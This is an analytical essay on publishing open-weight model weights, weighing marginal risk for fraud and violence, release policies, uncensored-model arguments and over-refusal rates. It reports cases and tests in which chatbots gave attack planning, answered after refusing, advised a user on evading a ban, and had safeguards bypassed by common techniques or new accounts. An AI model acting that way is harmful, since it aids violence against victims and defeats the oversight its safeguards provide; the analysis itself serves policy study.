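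The potential losses from fraud are more serious. If twenty million more people each lost $5,000, the total would be $100 billion, the low end of the post's estimate for pandemics. People who think fraud belongs in the argument can add that such losses are much easier to forecast than a pandemic nobody has yet caused. A harm spread thinly over millions of people may also get less attention than it deserves, because no single disaster makes governments feel they have to act. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and that description probably fits fraud even better.

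The difficulty is that s varies greatly between abilities. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, no other downloadable model could build attacks that well, so s for that ability was close to zero. Dozens of published models can already write a convincing letter from a bank, so for that s is close to one. If 95% of those twenty million frauds would have happened anyway with an older model, the new one's marginal risk is only $5 billion, and B might well be larger.

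Many smaller crimes would justify withholding a model only if three conditions held together. The new model would have to do something for criminals that published models do badly. Closed services would have to be good at catching the same criminals, who would otherwise just pay to use those services. Cheaper defences, such as banks delaying suspicious payments, would have to leave most of the harm in place. Society can also learn from frequent small harms in a way it can't from a pandemic, since a rise in fraud after one release would show up in the figures and could inform the decision about the next.

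A model that could run a whole scam by itself for weeks, finding victims and keeping up each conversation, might meet the first condition. Today's small open-weight models probably can't do that reliably, but a successor might. Fraudsters also use stolen customer records and hijacked accounts, so withholding a model because of its hacking ability would prevent some fraud too. For now, hacking ability is a better reason to withhold a model than skill at writing scam messages.

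### Between publishing and withholding

"Withholding" covers several policies, and they suit different crimes.

| Policy | What happens to the weights | Example | Likely effect on fraud and murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | They stay with the developer, which may still sell access | Anthropic's Claude models | Small while older open-weight models do the job |
| Staged access | The developer widens access step by step and publishes last, if at all | GPT-2 in 2019 | Can reveal how fraudsters use a model before the last step |
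| Delay until defences are ready | The developer publishes after defenders have had time to prepare | Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3, in a very short form | Useful if banks and phone companies act in time; little use against murder |
| Vetted access | Only approved people can use the model, usually without holding the weights | Claude Mythos Preview | Hard to apply, since the useful skills are ordinary ones |

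Staged release has the longest record. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, checking for misuse at each step, and published the largest in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This was sensible when so little was known about the technology, but it worked partly because nobody else was about to publish a much better model. A developer that takes nine months today may find that two or three rivals have overtaken its model.

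Delay makes most sense for hacking, because software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, which protects anyone who installs the repair. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Z.ai's own two-week delay could hardly have been long enough to fix much. For fraud, the equivalent repair would be something like a bank finishing a new check on payments, which takes far longer than a model stays new, and there is no comparable repair for a person's home address or daily routine. Delay also needs an end date or a condition for ending, such as the repair of a certain share of known flaws, or it becomes full withholding.

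Vetting lets defenders use a dangerous model while keeping it from strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also set up tiers of access, with selected security partners using GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. But Z.ai objects to permanent vetting. Baptista and Chen report its argument that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. The complaint is fair, since volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone depends on and are unlikely to be among the first a large company approves.

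It isn't clear whom a developer would vet to prevent fraud, because shops, charities and customer service departments all have legitimate uses for a model that writes persuasively and keeps up thousands of friendly conversations. Vetting would work much better for outside safety researchers, because there are few of them and their purpose is easy to check. The LessWrong writer thinks publishing weights would have substantially smaller benefits if AI companies gave these researchers better access to closed models.

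## The view that weights should be published and offenders held responsible

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, thinks the people who misuse a model should be held responsible, rather than its developer. Delaying a model, vetting its users and withholding its weights all make the developer responsible for what strangers might do. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that most regulation works through liability, which falls on the person who does harm and not on the maker of the general-purpose tool they used. Howard would regulate risky uses of models, such as medical ones, but not their training.

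People who share this premise disagree about refusals. Some accept models that refuse by default but oppose rules that keep the weights from the public. Others also object to the refusals, because they think a model should do what the owner of the computer it runs on tells it to do.

### What the public gets from the weights

Howard mainly worries that safety rules will concentrate power among people with full access to the best models. He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, so a government that insists on safety will end up letting the public use the best models only through a narrow service. People inside the company that built a model can still study it, retrain it and use it without limits. Howard expects anyone who craves power to seek the same access by theft, by bribery, or by spending about $100 million to train their own model.

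*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists more everyday benefits. A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model without sending its records to another company. Developers can adapt one to a language big companies serve badly. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas closed-model companies regularly retire theirs. More people also get a say in what a model will discuss, which a closed developer decides alone.

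The paper has 25 authors, some from organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but it is cautious about the size of these benefits. It says that published weights don't reveal the training data, which some research needs, and are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply AI chips. It also says the economic gains are largely undocumented.

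*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, goes much further and calls these models the only thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, but a dissident has good reason to prefer a model that leaves no record on a company's servers. So does a person planning a murder, and nothing in the weights can restrict that privacy to the dissident.

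### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues also set out a method for judging marginal risk. The analyst has to state what open models are being compared with, such as older technology or closed models, and then works through six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the crime, how someone would use the model to commit it, and what skills and resources that person has.
2. **Existing risk.** Find out how common and how harmful the crime is without open models.
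3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already stops it, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add once those defences have done their work.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask whether new or better defences could cope with the addition, including defences that use AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

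Frightening demonstrations of AI misuse usually cover only the first step. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each of a different misuse, and found six incomplete. One described how low-skilled scammers could use a language model to write personalised phishing emails, but it did not examine whether those emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems.

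In the paper's worked examples, the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could make such images once somebody had adapted a model for the purpose, and the authors saw no easy defence.

### An invoice fraud and a planned killing

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the bookkeeper of a small building firm and asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account. People ran this fraud long before language models existed. Mail filters catch some of the messages, some banks check that the name on a payment matches the account, and a bookkeeper who calls the supplier on a known number will stop most of the rest.

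A model can make the letter more convincing, but that telephone call would still expose the fraud. A closed model would probably write the letter too, because it looks like ordinary business correspondence. Published weights therefore add little to any single attempt. They could matter more if the fraudster can now write to ten thousand bookkeepers instead of fifty and some of them don't telephone. How much more would have to be measured, but the extra defences are at least cheap: more telephone calls, and banks that hold a first payment to a new account for a day.

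Suppose someone who means to kill a former partner asks a downloaded model for a plan. The killer in such cases usually knows where the victim lives and works. Existing defences include court orders, the police, refuges that keep their addresses secret, friends who notice warning signs, and the prospect of many years in prison. Facts that the killer already has or could find with a search engine add no marginal risk, but the model might add some by helping to trace a victim who has moved or by encouraging someone who is wavering.

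The choice of baseline matters more for the killing than for the fraud. The downloaded model may add only a little to what a search engine provides, but using it instead of a closed service that refuses and keeps a record removes a chance to prevent the crime. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, but warn against assuming that closed services are safe, since people get past their safeguards too. New defences are also harder to find against killing than against fraud. Any conclusion about the killing is uncertain, because nobody else knows what someone asked a private model unless the police later seize the computer.

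Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk, doesn't count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the framework, later argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. A phishing email can read like any other email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The main defences therefore have to work where the crime happens, as mail scanners and lists of dangerous websites do.

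This is a good account of why refusal has limits against fraud, but it applies less well to murder. Someone who types that they want to kill their wife has given the model enough context to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

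Cullen's reply seems right and has become more persuasive since. An agent that runs a whole scam has most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought models lacked, unless a careful fraudster splits up the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't put all the responsibility on the offender either. Defences outside the model cost the rest of society a great deal, and Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, since developers profit from the good uses. The two know of no legal tool that would make developers pay. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover inference providers but not people who run a model on their own computers.

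### The American recommendation of 2024

The American government reached a similar position. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of published weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments. NTIA considered restricting the weights of powerful models, promoting openness, or watching the risks closely while preparing to act. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) recommended the third option. The agency thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* left open the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

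The agency acknowledged that if it waits for evidence, the evidence may arrive only after someone has built or released the dangerous model. It suggested, among other things, measuring how long published models take to match closed ones, since that lag is in effect the government's warning time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that the lag for hacking is now only months, but doesn't conclude that the United States should restrict weights. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Hedlin wants the United States to make building its own, safer models a national priority.

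### When the next model is better

A low marginal risk can rise with the next release, as hacking shows. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. As their sixth step requires, they listed their assumptions, which were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Since GLM-5.3 was released, it has been irresponsible to rely on the 2024 finding, even though writing attacks differs from finding flaws and defenders did get the strongest tools first.

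The paper says that its conclusions would become outdated and that its framework should guide fresh assessments as models improve. That is a reasonable answer, but it demands a lot of developers. Someone has to repeat the analysis before each new model is released, because a finding of high marginal risk is of little use once the weights are public. The burden of proof also matters. If critics have to demonstrate the risk first, weak evidence favours publication, even though publication cannot be reversed.

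Three of the 2024 authors, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, make a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, with highly capable models remaining widely available. They therefore want society to put more effort into resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. Their argument now assumes that an offender turned away by one developer can soon get similar help from another, whereas it previously assumed that the models were weak.

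This argument is stronger than the one from thin evidence, but it is partly self-fulfilling. Capable models stay widely available because developers keep publishing them, and the few leading companies could each delay a new ability by some months. Resilience also protects some people better than others. Banks, telephone companies and software makers can prepare for better-equipped criminals, but someone hiding from a violent former partner can do much less. Much of what would help that person, such as more places in refuges, was already worth having before AI became a concern.

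### Efficiency or transformation

Research on terrorism offers some support for publication, although it isn't mainly about weights. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) start from two lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, one of them co-written by Ronald Clarke, the criminologist associated with situational crime prevention. They sort the lists' nineteen items, such as cheap, reliable, simple and hard to detect, under capability, availability and effect.

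On capability, they find that AI saves terrorists time in making propaganda and researching targets, but find little evidence of new kinds of attack. Terrorists could already study a building from a laptop. Availability is plainly high. They are most sceptical about effect, because joining a violent movement is a slow, social process, and propaganda competes for attention with everything else machines now produce. Terrorists adopt new ways of communicating early, but for attacks they tend to use what is at hand, such as knives and vehicles.

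Glazzard and colleagues also think exaggerating threats does harm. Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Politicians later warned of cyberterrorism, yet nobody can confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Spending on imagined attacks also leaves less money for preventing likelier ones. The researchers admit that nobody has tested either list of criteria against evidence, so their framework is more a way of organising judgement than a proven predictor.

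Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then a stripped model on private hardware is close to ideal, because it needs no account, leaves no record at any company, and has no provider who could cut the user off. On this view, terrorists' preference for ordinary tools is a reason to worry more about stripped models.

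The reply is convincing about availability. Running an open-weight model at home even removes one obstacle that Glazzard and colleagues mention, terrorists' fear that using AI exposes them to surveillance. But Hadley has a leading model in mind, and leading models are still too large to run at home, though small models may catch up.

It also doesn't settle how much effect AI has, since people adopt plenty of tools that make little difference to what they achieve. Hadley argues that small pushes add up over a long conversation, especially for somebody drifting towards violence alone. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study how the Islamic State innovates, take a middle view. They think AI makes the likelier scenarios only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can compound over time. So "efficiency, not transformation" is less reassuring than it sounds. It is also a claim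 about terrorism and doesn't carry over to fraud, where doing the same thing faster and more cheaply may be most of what a criminal wants.

### The owner's choice

Eric Hartford, who publishes versions of open-weight models that don't refuse, gives four reasons for such models in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Different cultures and political groups deserve models that reflect their own values, not only those of an American company. Refusals get in the way of lawful work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it. People who want to build their own rules into a model need one without somebody else's. Finally, Hartford writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

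Hartford compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which all do what their owners want, and ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with the output. Hartford thinks it is plainly good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, but objects to applying the same limits to a model on a private machine.

Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto startup that was selling this idea by 2026. The company offers a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its safeguards and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its intended customers are security testers and other developers who are tired of refusals. The company says the model's skills carry over unchanged, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. Its complaints that ordinary models refuse too much also deserve some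 caution, because it earns money when people agree.

A spokesperson told Gizmodo that even this company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or material on self-harm. The startup evidently accepts that a seller may refuse some requests, but disagrees with other companies about which ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

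### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse

Many people have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. Security testers write attack code to check a client's defences, and that code looks the same as a criminal's. A security executive told NPR that models without refusals can help catch offenders, and Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, said that police may use them to simulate attacks. Online moderators need software that will read threats and sometimes produce examples for testing a filter. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including abusive behaviour.

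Publishing weights also lets people remove political censorship from a model. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political content, and their models reach users everywhere. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them. Perplexity could do this only because DeepSeek had released the weights, and few people outside China would call it misuse. But people who can remove a model's political refusals can in practice also remove its refusals about murder.

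These users don't all need the same thing, and some could manage with less than a fully stripped model.

| Use | How refusals get in the way | Whether something narrower would do |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Legitimate attack code looks criminal | Often: developers can vet firms, though small teams may wait |
| Crime fiction | Violent themes set off refusals | Yes: better-judged refusals, since a plot rarely needs a workable method |
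| Police investigation | Officers need to imitate or analyse offenders | Yes: police forces are easy to identify |
| Moderation | The model has to read and produce abuse | Mostly: large platforms can get special access, volunteers less easily |
| Escaping political censorship | The model avoids subjects its developer's government forbids | No: users need to be able to change the model themselves |

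It is harder to say how often models wrongly refuse requests. When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. These complaints show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often, because they leave out the harmless requests that the model answered. The Artificial Analysis index is better evidence because it also tests harmless requests.

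Even a low error rate can affect many people, because most people who ask about crime aren't criminals. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests that touch on violence or fraud, 100 come from people who mean to do harm. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the others will refuse 80 harmful requests and 1,998 innocent ones, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes. If it wrongly refuses only one innocent request in a thousand, the mistakes fall to about 100. Developers therefore gain a lot from telling the two groups apart more accurately.

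Mistaken refusals don't show that refusing is wrong. A novelist who gets an unhelpful answer loses a few minutes, and preventing one killing is worth a great many lost minutes. Open weights also make these mistakes easier to live with, because a user whom the model keeps refusing can change it or choose another. A customer of a closed model can only complain, so default refusals are in that respect easier to justify in an open-weight model.

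### What ownership doesn't settle

Hartford is right that owners have a strong claim to decide what happens on their own machines. But owning a tool doesn't give anyone a right to have it made a certain way. Many colour photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, and the people who bought them have no serious grievance. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help plan murders takes nothing from the user, who can download a different model or none.

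The argument from ownership therefore supports letting people modify models they already have. It doesn't require developers to leave refusals out, or settle whether they should publish the weights of a model that would be very dangerous without refusals. Howard's comparison with general-purpose tools has a similar gap. Howard argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. A new medicine also does nothing until somebody uses it, yet governments test medicines before allowing their sale, rather than only punishing people who misuse them.

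Owning a copy of a model also doesn't justify distributing a version with its safeguards removed. Altering a model to help write one's own novel affects hardly anyone else, but someone who posts the altered copy for thousands of strangers, or sells access to it, is a supplier. Suppliers remain responsible for their own part even if they tell users that they are responsible for what they do. How much blame a supplier deserves depends partly on how much the model helps the few users who want to hurt or defraud someone.

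## How much do models help people plan violence?

Several killers and suspected killers of the past two years talked to an AI model before the attack. In the best-known cases it was ChatGPT, a closed model. These cases show that people planning violence use AI models, but it is much harder to tell whether the models made a difference.

### Five cases

In January 2025 a 37-year-old military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and was the only person to die. Police released details of the bomber's questions to ChatGPT, as Grimm reported for the website Tom's Hardware. The logs show searches for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. They don't show whether the bomber could have built the bomb without ChatGPT.

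In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Security Management cites researchers who say the teenager also spent months refining a plan with a chatbot. It isn't clear what the chatbot added to the plan, and stabbing classmates takes little technical knowledge.

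A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people. Mother Jones obtained the 20-year-old defendant's chat logs, which show ChatGPT answering a question about handling the gun less than three minutes before the shooting began. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT also gave advice about timing and publicity during months of conversation (The Decoder, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*). Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company in April 2026 (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT gave only information available elsewhere on the internet and did not promote illegal activity.

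The fullest record comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother in February 2026, then six people at a school and herself. She had sent ChatGPT about 29,000 messages, according to ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026). OpenAI confirms that it banned her account eight months before the attack and did not tell the police. It said at the time that nothing pointed to an imminent attack, but its chief executive later apologised. The shooter continued using ChatGPT through a second account.

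Other claims about Tumbler Ridge come from survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government, who are all suing OpenAI. The latest court filing, from 8 December 2026, alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories with the shooter as the main character, often answered a request it had just refused when she tried again, and advised her on avoiding another ban. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times, which is about 6% of her 29,000 messages, and urged her 500 times to seek professional help. Both accounts could be true. The refusal rate for harmful requests is unknown, because nobody has said how many of her messages were harmful.

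In August 2026 police found a woman and her 14-year-old son dead at their home in Acton, Massachusetts. Prosecutors charged her other son, 17, with both murders, and the court entered a plea of not guilty. The district attorney said the teenager had used the internet and ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who lives with the victims already knows where they are and when they sleep, and the prosecutor's summary doesn't show that any answer was useful.

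By July 2026, a wider tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism listed over 30 publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which the group says AI gave practical help. The group links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. AI's link to the violence may be weak, because so many people use ChatGPT that some attackers would appear in a count like this even if ChatGPT had helped none of them. The tracker must also miss cases, since, as DW points out, security agencies often don't disclose how an attacker used AI.

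### Why the known cases involve closed models

None of the five cases is known to involve a model that the attacker downloaded. The obvious explanation is that offenders use what is at hand, which for most people is ChatGPT. Use of closed models may also be easier to discover, because it can be traced to an account with the company, and a model run on a private computer has no such account. After the Florida shooting, OpenAI found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police.

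Five cases are too few to establish how many attackers use private models, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all attackers who use AI run a private model, and investigators discover four in five cases of ChatGPT use but only one in five cases of private use. Then a fifth of known cases would involve private models, and a set of five known cases would have about a one-in-three chance of including none. The five cases are therefore consistent with almost any share of private use up to about half, though the first explanation is simpler and probably accounts for most of the pattern.

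The closest thing to a documented case with an open-weight model comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram for a study published by a Cambridge University programme. They said the group's two main factions had used AI for weapons, tactical planning, security and reviewing missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools they named included DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights. But they listed it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which suggests they used DeepSeek's ordinary app.

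The interviews show that organised groups as well as lone teenagers use these tools, and more extensively than many researchers had believed. But it's impossible to tell from them how the same missions would have gone without AI.

### The counter-terrorism benchmark

Researchers can't rerun an attack without the model to see what difference it made, so they test the models instead. The most relevant test for open weights is Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The group had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (its press release says 151), and the pilot covered 26 of them. Testers asked each question once, in English, and did not try again after a refusal. Some prompts stated a wish to cause harm, some said the request was for research, and some gave no reason.

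The models refused outright in 57% of their answers. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content, so counting warnings as refusals would make the models seem much safer than they are.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the tester admitted a harmful purpose and 42% when the tester claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Some increase is reasonable, because a model that ignored the stated purpose would be less useful to real researchers. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a model has no way to check.

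Refusals also varied by weapon. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. Developers seem to have concentrated on explosives because they are the most notorious, although most murderers use more ordinary weapons. This focus may be partly justified, since people can learn more from a model about explosives than about knives.

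Whether a model was open or closed did not determine its safety ranking. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax, an open-weight model from China, close behind. So developers can train open-weight models to refuse about as well as closed ones. But the pilot also included two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

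These figures are less precise for single models than for the whole set. If the answers were spread evenly, each model gave about 92 answers, so a refusal rate near the average would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For any one kind of misuse, a model gave only three or four answers. The gap between stripped and ordinary models is far too large to be chance, but the order of two models with similar scores could be.

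### Comparing answers with a web search

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could have found without it, so a refusal rate alone doesn't measure it. The testers ran automated web searches for each request to collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. About a third of all answers gave usable uplift. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine gave answers that the graders judged accurate enough to act on.

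This is a better method than counting alarming answers, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. The model would add less for a patient attacker with months to spare, a library and helpful people on a forum, who could find more than the testers' searches did, and more for an impatient 16-year-old, who might find much less. The graders also judged only text, so they didn't test whether people could use what they read. Giving one group of people a model and another a search engine, then comparing their plans, would have shown that.

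Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls the results a lower bound because the testers never persisted after a refusal. They are a lower bound on how often the models would comply, but not necessarily on how much they would help someone plan violence, because an answer that looks useful to an expert may not help a beginner at all.

Hadley also argues for particular policies and offers to help developers use its list of misuses in their own tests. It paid for the pilot itself, so no AI company influenced the result, but someone with no stake in the recommendations should repeat the pilot.

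### The test of ten popular chatbots

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, published a test of ten popular chatbots it had run with CNN. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to the Taipei Times. They worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, and hinted at their motives.

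Eight of the ten chatbots helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave practical help about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of answers, compared with 76% for Claude. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence seven times.

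This test measured whether models would help, but not how much their help added to what a user could already find, because the testers didn't compare the answers with a web search. Some of the help was trivial to find. For example, ChatGPT supplied maps of a school campus, which many schools publish for visitors. Such a map is alarming only because of what the user asked before, so a conversation tests a model better here than a single question can. One of the refusals that Gizmodo quotes mentions that the user's questions had moved from revenge on bullies to a particular school.

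Meta and Microsoft said they had fixed the problems, Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models, and Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service. The testers had finished in December 2025, so the figures were partly out of date when they were published. DeepSeek could make similar fixes to its app, but not to the copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

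Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called the risk "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as proof. Claude's results show that developers can train a model to refuse far more often than most of the tested models did, but not that a refused user would give up. The center also relies on the results in its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*.

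### Hours instead of weeks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for the US Congress and has no commercial or campaigning interest in AI. In spring 2026, its staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced plans for attacks, two meant to kill many people and two meant to damage the electricity grid. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans would work.

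The safeguards responded every time by refusing, deleting information or suspending accounts, but the staff always got past them with common techniques. This suggests that closed services are not safe, although an offender who used one would still have left a record of suspended accounts.

GAO says the information "wasn't new", but the models turned it into workable plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO thinks the same job would otherwise take weeks or months. It doesn't seem to have timed anybody working without a model, so its estimate of the time saved is an expert judgement. GAO's staff were also capable adults doing their jobs, and a distressed teenager might do worse.

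Faster planning makes an attack more likely only if planning was holding the attacker back, so someone who still has to find materials and build a device may gain little. But slow planning also protects people, because it gives a parent time to find a notebook, a friend time to report a threat, or the planner time to lose interest. Emily Klein, who works against online extremism, told DW that AI can shorten the early stages of the path to violence, before a person begins to research an attack. If so, AI may add to the risk more by reducing the time in which an attack could be prevented or abandoned than by saving the planner work.

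### What holds a would-be killer back

A person who is thinking about killing may not know how, may be unsure they want to, may lack the means, or may fear getting caught. Any of these can stop them, and models affect each one differently.

| What holds the person back | What a model could add | What a refusal could change |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Little for knives and most guns, more for bombs | Slows people who won't look elsewhere |
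| Lack of resolve | Approval, rehearsal and company | Could take these away, and could add doubt if the model also responds to distress |
| Lack of means | Advice about getting a weapon, but no weapon | Little where weapons are easy to get |
| Fear of capture | Advice on avoiding detection | Withholds the advice, but can't create a record of private use |

Lack of knowledge probably isn't what stops most people from committing violence. The attacker in the Finnish case used a knife, and the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case say the shooter told ChatGPT that she owned a large collection of guns. A model could give a bomber useful knowledge, which is one reason it makes sense that models refuse questions about explosives most often.

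People who expect to die have little fear of capture. The Las Vegas bomber and the Tumbler Ridge shooter both died in their attacks, and the Florida defendant's logs contain many suicidal messages. Capture matters more to someone who plans to kill a spouse and survive. That person has a reason to avoid ChatGPT, because the police can obtain its records. A privately run open-weight model removes that worry, and refusals would not restore it, because the privacy comes from where the model runs.

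Models may matter most through their effect on a would-be attacker's resolve. A threat assessment expert, who tries to identify and stop attackers in advance, told Mother Jones that young mass shooters are often highly ambivalent about killing and about dying. If that is right, a model they talk to every night may influence whether some of them attack.

### Information and encouragement

OpenAI's main defence in the Florida case, that the facts were available elsewhere, covers information but not encouragement. The share of refused people who get equally good help elsewhere (s in the earlier formula) is probably close to one for facts about knives and guns. It is probably lower for encouragement, though violent forums and stripped models can supply that too.

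In April 2026, a Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT by pretending to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted at first, but after the reporter opened a new account, it gave about 20 minutes of tactical advice and cheerful approval before its safeguards took effect again. The reporter came close to stating a plan to commit murder but never did so directly. The same expert reviewed the conversation and found essentially nothing in it that addressed any mixed feelings the user might have. The tone of the answers is as worrying as the advice, although this was one reporter's test of one chatbot, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

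Threat assessment specialists also told the magazine about real cases in which a chatbot's advice and flattery had sped up someone's planning. Other people intervened before any violence happened. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and the specialists see only people who come to their attention.

Klein told DW there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful or much more frequent. But he has seen lone attackers turn to chatbots for the kind of support that extremists in war zones used to give them over social media. Encouragement mattered before AI too, but a lonely person can now get it without finding a recruiter, who might be a police officer.

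A model that refuses can withhold information, though the user may then look it up. It can also withhold encouragement, but a bare refusal does nothing for somebody who is desperate. The expert thought that general phrases about safety would not work, especially alongside a lot of tactical advice, and that somebody should instead ask what is wrong, show concern and urge the person to tell an adult. The expert saw no evidence that chatbots can currently do this well enough.

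In December 2026, a group of 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to make chatbots withhold information that makes gun violence easier, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also asked for a "crisis protocol" that starts when a user mentions both guns and violent or suicidal intent. The protocol would stay on even if the user called the conversation a role play. Developers could train at least part of this into published weights, although other people could remove it.

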